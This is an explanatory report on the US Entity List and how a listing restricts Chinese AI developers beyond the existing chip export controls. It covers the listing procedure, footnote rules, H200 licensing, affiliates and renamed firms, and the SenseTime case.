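# The US Entity List as a way to restrict particular AI developers

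## What is the Entity List and how does a listing work?

The Entity List is a US government register of foreign companies, research institutes, public bodies and individuals. Suppliers need a licence to send American goods, software or technology to anyone on it. The list is a supplement to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting commercial and dual-use items. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, maintains it. It has included missile institutes, front companies buying for Iran and Pakistan, a textile mill and, in recent years, firms that develop artificial intelligence (AI) or supply its developers.

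A listing is an end-user control, which means it depends on who receives an item, regardless of what the item is or where it goes. The Congressional Research Service calls this an "actor-based approach" in *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The main controls on AI hardware depend instead on the product and its destination. They cover restricted AI chips, meaning advanced processors, and servers containing them, that US rules classify as 3A090 or 4A090. They apply to buyers in Macau and in Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. Supplying those chips to a Chinese AI developer therefore requires a licence whether or not the developer is on the Entity List.

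### Origins and growth

BIS first published the list in February 1997. According to the bureau's introduction, *Entity List*, the aim was to warn exporters about customers who might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction. That aim was still visible in BIS's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 744* (2004), where the first Chinese entry is an institute of the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology, which builds rockets.

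The big widening came in August 2008. With BIS's *Authorization To Impose License Requirements for Exports or Reexports to Entities* (2008), officials gained the power to list a foreign party for any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, even one involving no American product. BIS gave five examples:

- supporting terrorists
- strengthening the armed forces of states that sponsor terrorism
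- dealing in conventional weapons against US interests
- obstructing an official check on where exported goods ended up
- conduct that risks breaking the export rules

It described them as illustrative, and later governments used grounds well beyond them. In 2012, the Commerce Department declared human-rights abuse a ground for listing. It first used that ground in October 2019, against companies involved in the repression of minorities in Xinjiang. In 2023, BIS added Chinese entities working on advanced computing and AI, according to the Congressional Research Service.

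Kharon, which sells sanctions and trade data, counted more than 3,400 entities on the list in September 2025. A month later, WireScreen (2025), which sells data on Chinese companies, counted roughly 1,300 China-related parties. These counts suggest that a little under two-fifths of the list is China-related, but this is a rough estimate because the two firms may count aliases and branches differently.

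The list has grown unevenly. Koren and Spicher (2026), in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, calculated that BIS made additions every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024. It then made none between October 2025 and late June 2026, after Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce. Koren and Spicher argue that a list loses value when it stops growing, because procurement networks keep moving to new intermediaries. Teter (2026), in *Out of Control*, objects to the bargaining itself, because trading restrictions for economic concessions makes Washington's claim to be protecting national security harder to believe. Additions have since resumed. The Straits Times reported in *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) that the Commerce Department listed Megaspeed on 23 November 2026. US officials suspect the Singapore-based cloud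 company of helping to move Nvidia's AI chips to China.

### Who decides, and on what grounds

*BIS Meets Loper Bright* (Moloney, 2025) traces the list's legal authority back to the Export Administration Act of 1979. For years after that act lapsed in August 2001, presidents used emergency economic powers to keep the regulations in force. In 2018 Congress provided a permanent legal basis by passing the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which directs the Commerce Secretary to maintain a list of foreign persons who threaten US national security and foreign policy, and to restrict exports to them.

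Under the EAR, officials can add a party to the list if there is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that it has been involved, is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. This standard is low because officials need not show that the party broke any law, and a forecast of future conduct can be enough. Under the 2008 rule, however, they cannot use this test to list US persons.

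The End-User Review Committee applies the test. The Department of Commerce chairs it, and the other members are the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* lays out the procedure. Any member department may propose a change to the list, and the committee votes within 30 days unless all members agree to wait. Adding a name requires a majority, while removing or modifying an entry requires a unanimous vote. A department that loses a vote may appeal to a more senior committee, then to a review board and finally to the President.

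The target takes no part in the listing decision. ECRA exempts listings from the usual duty to publish a proposed rule and invite comments, so a firm may first learn of its listing from the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. The secrecy is also useful because a firm with advance warning could stockpile goods.

### Reading an entry

Beijing Moreget Creative Technology, a Chinese company that had sought American flight-simulation technology, is an ordinary case. BIS's *Addition of Entities, Revision of an Entry, and Removal of Entries* (2024) included it among 26 additions, most of which concerned Pakistani, Iranian or Russian procurement.

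| Field | Beijing Moreget's entry | Use to a seller |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Beijing Moreget Creative Technology Co., Ltd., under China | Identifies the restricted party |
| Aliases | Three, including Beijing Mojie Innovation Technology Co., Ltd. | Helps to catch orders under a variant name |
| Addresses | Five, all in Beijing | Helps to match a customer whose name looks unfamiliar |
| Licence requirement | All items subject to the EAR | Shows which goods need a licence |
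| Licence review policy | Presumption of denial | Shows how BIS will treat an application |
| *Federal Register* citation | Volume 89, 23 October 2024 | Leads to the notice that made the listing |

The listing restricts the company mainly through the licence requirement, which covers "all items subject to the EAR". "Subject to the EAR" means covered by US export rules, which apply to American items anywhere in the world and some foreign-made items that depend on American technology. "All items" includes EAR99, the residual class of goods that no entry on the US control list describes. A seller can ship most EAR99 goods to an ordinary Chinese customer without a licence, but needs one to ship the same goods to Beijing Moreget.

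A presumption of denial means BIS will refuse the licence unless there is a strong reason to grant it. Some listings cover fewer items or have a milder review policy, and some have a footnote that extends the licence requirement to more foreign-made goods. Licence exceptions, which are standing permissions to export without applying for a licence, are almost never available for a listed party. If an item already needs a licence because of what it is, BIS applies both the item's review policy and the party's, and refuses if either calls for refusal.

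The reasons for the listing are in the notice cited in the entry, not in the entry itself. BIS explained in one sentence that Beijing Moreget had acquired, or tried to acquire, US-origin items related to aviation simulation in support of China's military modernisation. Moloney criticises such notices for explaining too little. The listing took effect on the day of publication, but goods already on their way under an existing order had until 22 November to arrive without a new licence.

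An entry can include more than one address, and the same notice amended the entry for another Chinese firm, Chengdu Poyotencon Technology, solely to add a second one. BIS can also list an address without a name, for instance when several listed parties share it, and the restrictions then apply to every entity that uses that address.

### Who has to obey

A listing puts the duty to obtain a license on the seller. Under the EAR, the person making a shipment "may not, without a license from BIS" proceed when a listed party is the buyer, an intermediary, the consignee or the end user. The duty covers exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. It applies to foreign sellers as well as American ones, so a distributor in Malaysia reselling an American server has the same obligation as the manufacturer. The listed firm commits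 no offence by being listed or by asking for a quotation, and it can still trade in anything outside US jurisdiction.

The EAR section on the Entity List contains no knowledge requirement, but a broader provision, General Prohibition Five, forbids *knowingly* sending an item to an end user that the EAR prohibit. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that a fact is highly probable, and officials may infer it when a seller disregards or avoids the evidence. A seller who claims ignorance is therefore unlikely to succeed if the customer's own name is on a public list. Cases are harder when an unlisted trading company orders the goods and passes them on. The outcome then depends on what the seller knew about the real recipient and which warning signs it chose not to investigate.

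ECRA sets the penalties for violations. A wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Civil penalties do not require wilfulness and can reach $300,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also bar an offender from exporting. Koren and Spicher found that six of the seven US export enforcement actions in 2026, up to late June, arose from Entity List violations.

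### Getting off the list

A listed party may write to the committee's chair to ask for removal or a change to its entry, giving its reasons. BIS estimates that preparing a request takes 15 hours. The member departments then vote, and approval again requires unanimity. The EAR provide no further administrative appeal.

Some removal requests succeed, particularly when the firm offers something in return. In November 2025, BIS removed one entity listed under China, and six aliases of another, after commitments to strengthen export compliance (KPMG, *U.S. BIS removes entity, aliases from Entity List*, 2025). The October 2024 notice that added Beijing Moreget also removed two companies, one of them listed under six countries. Moloney nonetheless finds long delays in the process and urges BIS to publish a more realistic timetable.

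Listed companies can expect much less from the courts. Changji Esquel, which runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, sued after the Commerce Department listed it in 2020 over forced labour, an allegation the company disputes. It argued that ECRA's instruction to keep a list mentions weapons, terrorism, military programmes and critical infrastructure, but not human rights. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the listing. ECRA exempts these decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, under which American courts normally review agency actions. A challenger can therefore only claim that the agency acted *ultra vires*, meaning that it plainly exceeded its powers and broke a clear and mandatory prohibition. The judges likened such a claim to "a Hail Mary pass", a desperate last throw in American football. They also declined to examine whether specific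 facts supported the listing, so although the EAR's factual test binds the committee, courts are unlikely to check how the committee applied it.

The Chinese drone maker DJI had somewhat more success challenging its place on a different list, the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Courts review those designations for substantial evidence, a kind of scrutiny that Changji Esquel could not obtain. In *SZ DJI Technology Co. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), the D.C. Circuit rejected three of DJI's four arguments but sent the case back on the fourth. The Pentagon had blacked out its whole explanation for one finding, and the lower court had wrongly upheld that finding on other grounds. DJI remained on the list.

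In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Moloney thinks this might help listed firms challenge BIS, but that courts would probably still uphold the agency. A challenge looks even harder because *Loper Bright* rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, and ECRA exempts listings from that act. Teter, who is far more critical of BIS, also thinks a challenge is unlikely to succeed.

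### Other American lists

News reports call several American lists "blacklists", but the lists differ greatly in their effects. The harshest is the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals. It freezes a party's property within US reach and generally forbids Americans to deal with the party, whereas the Entity List does not restrict payments, investment or purchases *from* the listed firm. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke notes that Treasury sanctions also apply automatically to companies at least half owned by listed parties. BIS adopted a similar rule for the Entity List in September 2025 but soon suspended it, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension to 10 January 2027.

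The Pentagon's list, known as the 1260H list after the section of the 2021 defence act that created it, names Chinese military companies operating in the United States. A company on it cannot contract with the Departments of Defense or Homeland Security and loses access to some Energy Department funding, and its reputation may suffer. The list does not restrict exports. The Pentagon expanded it considerably in June 2026, and AI was among the sectors affected, according to DLA Piper's *DoD updates and expands list of Chinese military companies operating in US* (2026).

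BIS's own Military End-User List is the most similar to the Entity List. The same committee maintains it under the same voting rules, and it also requires sellers to get licences. But it covers only a designated set of items, so a company on it can still buy many ordinary American goods that would require a licence under an "all items" entry on the Entity List.

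## What does a listing add when AI chips are already restricted?

Listing a Chinese developer changes its access to the most powerful AI chips very little, because its suppliers already need a licence that BIS will normally refuse. A listing matters more for weaker chips and ordinary goods, and for some firms it also restricts chips made to order at foreign factories.

### The chip controls

BIS introduced the chip controls in October 2022. At first they covered chips that combined high processing power with fast connections to other chips, and Nvidia soon designed versions for China with slower connections. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection-speed test, so the controls then covered those versions too.

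Since then the main measure has been total processing performance (TPP), roughly the trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the top class, 3A090.a. Nvidia rates its H200 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the threshold. Some less powerful chips also fall into the top class if they have enough performance for their size, because otherwise a buyer could match a large chip by linking several small ones.

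The 2023 rule also created the headquarters test. From 17 November 2023, sellers needed a licence to supply restricted AI chips to any company that was headquartered in Macau or a Group D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent was. The company's own location made no difference, so a Chinese developer could not avoid the rule by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore. The test also covers a new Chinese laboratory from the day it opens, whereas officials have to identify a firm before they can list it.

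Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, so the controls depend on a foreign direct product rule. Such a rule brings foreign-made items under US controls if they were made using American technology or tools. The rule for AI chips applies whether or not the buyer is on the Entity List.

### The May 2026 guidance on foreign units

For about a year, some sellers doubted that the headquarters test was still in force. The confusion began with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences for AI chips almost everywhere in the world. As part of that rule, BIS moved the headquarters requirement for the top class of chips from a section on end users to the section containing the new worldwide requirement. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the new rule, which left some sellers unsure whether the older requirement had lapsed too.

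In *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), published on 31 May 2026, BIS stated that sellers needed a licence to supply these items to Chinese-headquartered companies in "all destinations outside the United States". The requirement dated from 2023, so the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule had never suspended it.

Trade lawyers mostly accepted the guidance as a clarification of existing law. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) used that word in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, and noted that BIS had published on a weekend, which is rare. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* described the requirement as fully in force since November 2023. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) attributed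 the guidance to "industry confusion" about the May 2025 announcement.

A report by the news outlet NTD, *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, suggested that America's best chips might have been reaching Chinese companies' subsidiaries in places like Malaysia for almost a year. This is compatible with the lawyers' reading, since sellers can act as if a requirement has gone while it is still law. BIS also told legitimate data centre operators that the guidance did not oblige them to stop using chips they already had. That reassurance would have had little purpose if officials thought no such chips had been delivered, though the number delivered remains unknown.

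BIS formally withdrew the Diffusion Rule in November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The new rule required a licence to send restricted AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempted US-headquartered companies that meet reporting conditions. It also restricted some remote access (using chips over the internet without possessing them).

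### The H200 route

BIS loosened the general rules in one respect in January 2026. Until then, it reviewed applications to send H200s to China under a presumption of denial. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both limits, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell data centre chips do not.

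The seller must meet several conditions. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers, and the exports may not delay American orders. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export. The seller must also certify that end-user controls do not prohibit the transaction, and that the buyer will prevent restricted parties from using the chips remotely.

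The route also covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. A presumption of denial still applies to Chinese companies' units elsewhere, so a Chinese developer is more likely to get a licensed H200 for a data centre in Beijing than for one in Singapore.

*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) reported an estimate that the policy would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s. Tang and Tran doubted that American officials could verify that buyers were meeting the conditions once the chips were in China, where a buyer could pass them on or use a shell company to hide the real user.

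Far fewer chips reached users in China. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived in mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, US licenses allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland.

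Nvidia then stopped shipping these chips to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter ending 25 October, but had no plans for more. The company gave no reason. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing was restricting imports to reduce dependence on American technology. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, and several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

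American licensing does not seem to have been the main obstacle to sales by then. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster. The January rule remains in place, so sales could resume if Nvidia and Beijing both wanted them to.

### What a standard listing adds

A listing restricts an AI developer's access to ordinary goods such as general-purpose processors, network switches, storage equipment and commercial software. Suppliers can usually sell all of these to an unlisted laboratory in China without a licence.

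A listing does not cover published software, including most open-source code, because it is not subject to the EAR, so a listed laboratory can still download it. Many foreign-made components also contain too little controlled American content to be covered. A listing therefore hurts most when a developer depends on a particular American product and has no good foreign substitute.

A listing also stops suppliers from using a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing to sell AI hardware to the listed developer. The 2023 rule created this exception, which lets sellers send China certain less powerful data centre chips, and some powerful gaming graphics cards, after notifying BIS and giving it time to object.

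A listed developer also effectively cannot buy H200s under the January rule. The seller must certify that end-user controls do not prohibit the sale, and the Entity List is one of those controls. A seller might argue that the listed buyer's presumption of denial no longer applies, because the rule tells officials to use its own review policy when an application qualifies for more than one, but the seller would still have to make the certification. The ban on restricted remote users also prevents an approved Chinese buyer from letting a listed developer use its H200s over the internet.

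### Footnotes 1, 4 and 5

A standard listing does not restrict a foreign-made chip that is outside US jurisdiction, but a footnote to the entry can.

Footnote 1 applies to Huawei and many of its affiliates. BIS developed it in 2020, after Huawei kept getting chips it had designed from foreign factories despite its 2019 listing. The footnote covers items made directly from specified American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment derives from them. Almost all advanced chip factories use such equipment. A factory needs a licence if Huawei is a party to the transaction, or if the factory knows the item will go into something Huawei makes, buys or orders. Huawei therefore cannot avoid the rule simply by having another company place the order.

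Footnote 4 works in a similar way. BIS created it in October 2022 and first applied it to 28 Chinese organisations that were already on the list. They included national supercomputing centres, the processor designers Phytium and Hygon, and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek and Yitu. BIS later applied it to other firms, including the AI chip designers Biren and Moore Threads. Footnote 4 is the most important of the three footnotes for AI developers because it covers chips far too weak to count as restricted AI chips.

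Footnote 5 covers chipmaking equipment. BIS created it in December 2024 through *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). In a companion notice, BIS assigned it to firms including SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, and several newer chip plants. The footnote can require a licence for a machine made in a third country. It affects an AI developer indirectly, by making it harder for Chinese factories to produce the chips the developer might buy instead of Nvidia's.

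Even without a footnote, a foreign factory must presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in the top restricted class, under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It can overcome the presumption if, for example, the designer has approved status or a trusted packaging company confirms that the chip has too few transistors for that class. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November rule narrowed these options for some designers, depending on where they or their parent companies are based. An unlisted Chinese laboratory may therefore struggle to order an advanced chip even when the chip is not meant for AI.

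### Four buyers, before and after

The table applies the rules in force in early December 2026. It assumes that BIS names the company in each row and gives it a standard entry, except where a cell mentions footnote 4. "Denial" means that the seller needs a licence and BIS reviews the application under a presumption of denial.

| Buyer | Listed? | Top AI chips | H200-class chips | Ordinary components and software | Chips made to order at a foreign foundry |
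|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory in China | No | Denial | Licence, with case-by-case review if the seller meets the conditions | Usually no licence | AI chips: denial. Simpler chips: usually no licence |
| | Yes | Denial | Denial | Denial | Standard entry: little change. Footnote 4: licence for almost any chip |
| Its Singapore subsidiary | No | Denial | Denial | Usually no licence | AI chips: denial. Simpler chips: usually no licence |
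| | Yes | Denial | Denial | Denial | Standard entry: little change. Footnote 4: licence for almost any chip |
| Independent Singapore data centre operator | No | Licence, since 19 November 2026 | Licence, since 19 November 2026 | Usually no licence | AI chips: licence. Simpler chips: usually no licence |
| | Yes | Denial | Denial | Denial | AI chips: denial. Footnote 4: licence for almost any chip |
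| US-incorporated subsidiary of a Chinese firm | No | No licence for delivery in the US | No licence for delivery in the US | No licence for delivery in the US | No licence for delivery in the US |
| | Yes | Not available | Not available | Not available | Not available |

Being unlisted does not help the Singapore subsidiary buy AI chips, because the headquarters test already applies to it. For ordinary goods, the result depends on which company BIS lists. Linklaters' *Commerce Department Enhances Entity List Restrictions* notes that a listing traditionally did not cover affiliates that BIS had not named. This is the case again while the Affiliates Rule, which extends listings to majority-owned foreign firms, remains suspended. Listing only the Chinese parent would therefore leave the subsidiary in its "No" row, provided it was buying for itself and not for the parent.

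A listing makes the greatest difference to the independent operator's purchases of top AI chips. Until 19 November 2026, a Singapore-owned company could generally buy them without a licence, so a listing could introduce a licence requirement with a presumption of denial. The new country requirement has reduced the difference, but an unlisted operator's purchases may still be approved. If it plans to provide a large amount of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies, its suppliers also need a licence for that purpose.

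BIS cannot list an American subsidiary under the ordinary listing test, which does not apply to US persons, including companies incorporated in the United States. The headquarters test does not cover domestic sales either. Asia Times described Aivres, a California server maker, as a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server group listed since 2023. It quoted a Chinese financial columnist who said Aivres had been buying Nvidia's Blackwell chips legally "as a US entity". The columnist expected sanctions on Aivres to end these purchases, but BIS would need some other measure, such as an order, issued after a violation, barring the company from exporting. Licence requirements still apply when an American subsidiary sends restricted chips abroad, and a domestic supplier may not sell to the subsidiary knowing that an illegal export will follow.

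### Is listing a Chinese developer only symbolic?

There is a strong case that a listing is symbolic if the aim is to deny a developer in China the best chips. A supplier's application for a license to sell the developer Blackwell chips faces a presumption of denial whether or not the developer is listed. Smugglers who supply the developer are already breaking the law, so a listing gives them little further reason to stop.

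The best argument that a listing adds something is that it restricts access to chips just below the top level, which Washington has been willing to let unlisted Chinese companies buy. Before 2026, the strongest chip those companies could legally buy was Nvidia's H20, which Tang and Tran describe as about six times less powerful than the H200. Suppliers needed a licence to sell the H20 to a listed developer even when other Chinese customers could buy it freely. The gap between listed and unlisted firms then widened when a route opened for H200 sales.

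Several Chinese internet companies each received about 10,000 H200s, roughly 13 times the threshold BIS set for a significant supply of computing power in its November 2026 rule on remote access. That threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. A listed competitor would have had to find equivalent computing power elsewhere.

A listing can also outlast changes in the general rules. BIS relaxed its H200 policy with a single rule that took effect on publication, and the May 2025 announcement left sellers unsure for a year about the headquarters test. A company selling to a listed firm could not have relied on either change. Removing the firm from the list would have required a separate, unanimous committee vote, although a government that wanted a trade deal could still press for that vote.

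This protection matters less while Nvidia is not shipping H200s and Beijing is holding back imports, because unlisted developers cannot get many new ones either. The effect of a listing on a developer in China is therefore larger when its unlisted competitors can buy more. The effect was considerable when H200s were arriving in the autumn of 2026. It is much smaller now, unless the developer designs its own chips and BIS adds footnote 4 to its entry.

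## Does a listing follow a firm that renames itself or buys through affiliates?

A listing follows a company that changes its name. But under the rules in force in early December 2026, it does not extend to a separately incorporated subsidiary, even a wholly owned one. The Affiliates Rule covered such subsidiaries for six weeks in the autumn of 2025, until the United States suspended it as part of a trade truce with China.

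### New names, branches and separate companies

The test today is whether the buyer is "legally distinct" from the listed party. A company normally becomes legally distinct by incorporating separately, which lets it own property and sign contracts in its own right.

If an AI laboratory listed by BIS registers a new name, it is still the same legal person, so its suppliers still need a licence. According to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, reissued November 2025), a seller whose checks show that a customer is the listed party should follow the entry wherever the customer is located. But many sellers compare customers' names with the list, which can miss a new name that BIS has not yet added.

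A branch or operating division has no legal identity of its own, so a listing covers it too. BIS has been less consistent about branches abroad. When it published the Affiliates Rule in the Federal Register (2025), it gave the example of a listed Chinese company's sales office in Malaysia, which it said the listing did not cover under the old standard unless BIS had listed the office separately or there was information that the goods were meant for the Chinese company. The reissued FAQs are more recent and contain no such geographical limit. Since a branch is part of the company, it is also hard to see how goods sold to the branch could be meant for anyone else. For both reasons, a cautious seller would apply for a licence before supplying a listed company's foreign branch.

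If the listed laboratory sets up a subsidiary in Shenzhen, the subsidiary can generally buy American network switches for its own use without a licence, and so can the laboratory's parent and sister companies. But the subsidiary may not buy them on the laboratory's behalf. BIS warns that any company acting as an agent, front or shell for a listed party is probably breaking the export rules, whether or not the two have common owners.

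The laboratory's founders could also leave and start a new company. The listing would not follow them, their investors or their staff, because the new company is a separate legal entity. BIS could list it, but would first have to identify it and find grounds, such as evidence that it was acting for the laboratory.

Renaming a firm or buying through affiliates matters mainly for ordinary components and software, and for the simpler foreign-made chips that footnote 4 covers, because the headquarters test still applies to the best AI chips.

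### Aliases and addresses

BIS can extend an entry by adding aliases. An alias is supposed to be another name for the same party, but some aliases look like the names of separate companies. BIS's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2020) listed FiberHome Technologies Group, a Chinese telecommunications company, with eight aliases, including FiberHome International Technology Co., Ltd. and FiberHome Telecommunication Technologies Co., Ltd. Yet BIS gave a FiberHome subsidiary in Nanjing its own entry. A seller cannot tell from the format alone whether an alias is a second name or a second company, but this makes little difference in practice because BIS applies the same licence requirements to every entity that an entry names.

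Adding an alias to a firm's entry takes more votes than listing a subsidiary separately, because the End-User Review Committee must be unanimous to modify an entry but needs only a majority to add a new one.

A company's listing does not automatically cover other firms at the same address. The exception is an address that BIS has listed separately because it sees a high risk that goods sent there will be diverted to a prohibited user. An address listing can cover a shell company that officials have never heard of, though the company can avoid it by moving.

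BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions Address Screening* (2024) strongly recommends checking addresses as well as names. A seller should treat a slightly altered address as a match, as with "123 Queens Road East" and "123 Queens Street East" in BIS's invented Hong Kong example. A seller who cannot confidently rule out a match should assume there is one.

### When a seller should investigate

BIS guidance is firmest when a customer has the same address as a listed party. The seller must then verify that the customer is not that party and does not intend to pass the goods to it. For a near match in name or address, BIS recommends detailed checks, such as comparing the two companies' officers, business activities and contact details.

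The guidance is milder when a seller knows that its customer is an affiliate of a listed company. BIS encourages the seller to confirm that the affiliate is a separate legal entity and that the goods will not end up with the listed company. If both are true, the seller does not need a licence under the listing. A seller who is still unsure can ask BIS for an advisory opinion.

Even the milder advice carries some legal weight, because ignoring a red flag can count as knowledge. For example, a distributor might receive an order from an unfamiliar company with the same director and telephone number as a listed laboratory. If the distributor asked no questions and the goods reached the laboratory, it would struggle to argue that it didn't know where they were going.

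### SenseTime's reading of its listing

The effect of a listing can depend heavily on which member of a corporate group BIS names, as in the case of the AI company SenseTime. BIS listed it and other companies in October 2019 over alleged abuses in Xinjiang. The original entry was "Sense Time". In June 2020, BIS changed the main name to "Beijing Sensetime Technology Development Co., Ltd." and kept "Sense Time" as an alias.

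SenseTime took this to mean that BIS had listed only one company in the group. The *Risk Factors* (2021) section of its Hong Kong prospectus described the listing as restricting what Beijing SenseTime, "one of our subsidiaries", could buy. Axios' *Scoop* (2021) reported that lawyers at Hughes Hubbard & Reed had concluded the same. Bloomberg News' *Blacklisted China AI Firm Says Just One Unit Subject to Sanction* called the interpretation narrow and noted that people had generally understood the listing to be broader.

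The legally distinct standard strongly supports this reading. SenseTime identified the Beijing company as an indirect, wholly owned subsidiary of the group's parent, and a listing does not normally extend to a parent or sister company. The group also had not created new companies to escape the listing. SenseTime said its main companies in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hong Kong were incorporated between 2014 and 2017.

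The best argument against SenseTime's reading is the alias "Sense Time", which is the name of the whole group. BIS also described the 2020 change as adding a name and gave no sign that it meant to narrow the listing. But an alias normally refers to the party in the main entry, which was the Beijing company. When Axios asked the Commerce Department, a spokesperson referred to "Beijing SenseTime's placement on the Entity List" and, in the published reply, did not dispute the company's interpretation.

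It is less clear how separate the companies were in practice. The Beijing company owned 68 of the 100 patents that SenseTime considered material to its business. The prospectus gave the Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen companies the same business description. Axios also reported that the copyright notice on the group's main website named Beijing SenseTime in July 2021, but Shanghai SenseTime by 20 August, the day the group filed its prospectus.

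These facts suggest why a supplier to the Shanghai company might have worried about who would use its goods, though they do not show that anyone broke the law. If the supplier knew the goods were going to the Beijing company, it needed a licence whichever company placed the order. SenseTime adopted export compliance measures for the entire group and warned investors that suppliers might scrutinise it more closely.

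### How the Affiliates Rule works

If the Affiliates Rule returns, it will extend a listing to any foreign company that is at least 50% owned by listed parties, the same threshold the Treasury uses.

The seller adds together the stakes of all listed owners. The seller works down a chain of companies one at a time. If listed parties own at least half of a company, the rule restricts that company too, and its entire stake in the next company counts towards the threshold.

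| Ownership | Calculation | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Listed firm A owns 60% of B, and B owns 50% of C | A's 60% brings B under the rule, so all of B's 50% stake in C counts | The rule restricts both B and C |
| Listed firms A and D own 30% and 25% of E | 30% + 25% = 55% | The rule restricts E |
| Listed firm A owns 33% of F, which has no other listed owner | 33% is below 50% | The rule does not restrict F, but the seller must investigate |
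| Listed firm A owns 49% of G, and G owns 100% of H | A's 49% does not bring G under the rule, so none of G's stake in H counts | The rule restricts neither G nor H, but A's stake is a red flag |

In the first row, multiplying the stakes gives A an indirect interest of only 30% in C, but the rule still restricts C. BIS includes a similar chain among its examples, and the law firm Davis Polk also expected BIS to count indirect ownership as the Treasury does. In the last row, A has a larger indirect interest, 49% of H, but the rule does not restrict H. A listed company's share of the profits can therefore be a poor guide to whether the rule applies.

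When listed owners face different restrictions, the strictest ones apply. Suppose suppliers to A need a licence only for items on the US control list, and BIS reviews their applications case by case, while applications to supply D with anything subject to the EAR face a presumption of denial. E would then face D's restrictions, even though A owns more of it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Adopts 50% "Affiliates Rule"* explains that the same principle applies to footnotes. If one listed company owned 45% of a chip designer and a footnote 4 company owned another 5%, the footnote's controls on foreign-made chips would apply to the designer.

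The 33% stake in F is below the threshold, but the seller still has to make further checks. BIS treats significant minority ownership as a red flag, along with other close ties such as shared board members. The seller has to find out who owns the remaining 67%, because listed parties holding another 17% would bring the total to 50%. If the seller knows that a customer has a listed owner but cannot establish the size of the stake, a provision called Red Flag 29 requires the seller to get a licence before shipping, unless a licence exception applies.

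Liability is strict, so a seller could break the rule without knowing that a listed party owned its customer. The seller's knowledge would affect the penalty.

The rule would apply in every foreign country, so it would cover the Malaysian sales office. It would not apply to US companies such as Aivres, Inspur's subsidiary in California. A foreign affiliate could ask BIS to exclude it, and BIS could still list companies below the threshold individually.

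The rule would also extend restrictions only downward, from a listed company to the companies it owns. Listing Beijing SenseTime would not by itself restrict SenseTime's parent or its Shanghai company. The rule also would not restrict a new company that a listed laboratory's founders owned personally, unless BIS had listed the founders too. To reach as much of a group as possible, BIS would need to list the company at the top.

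BIS estimated that the rule would bring it 245 more licence applications and 35 more appeals a year. These figures are a poor measure of how many companies the rule would reach, because a seller may drop a customer instead of preparing an application that BIS will probably refuse, and one affiliate may account for several applications.

### From adoption to suspension

The rule took effect on 29 September 2025, the day BIS announced it. A temporary licence still allowed sales to affiliates in certain allied countries and to some joint ventures with American or allied companies.

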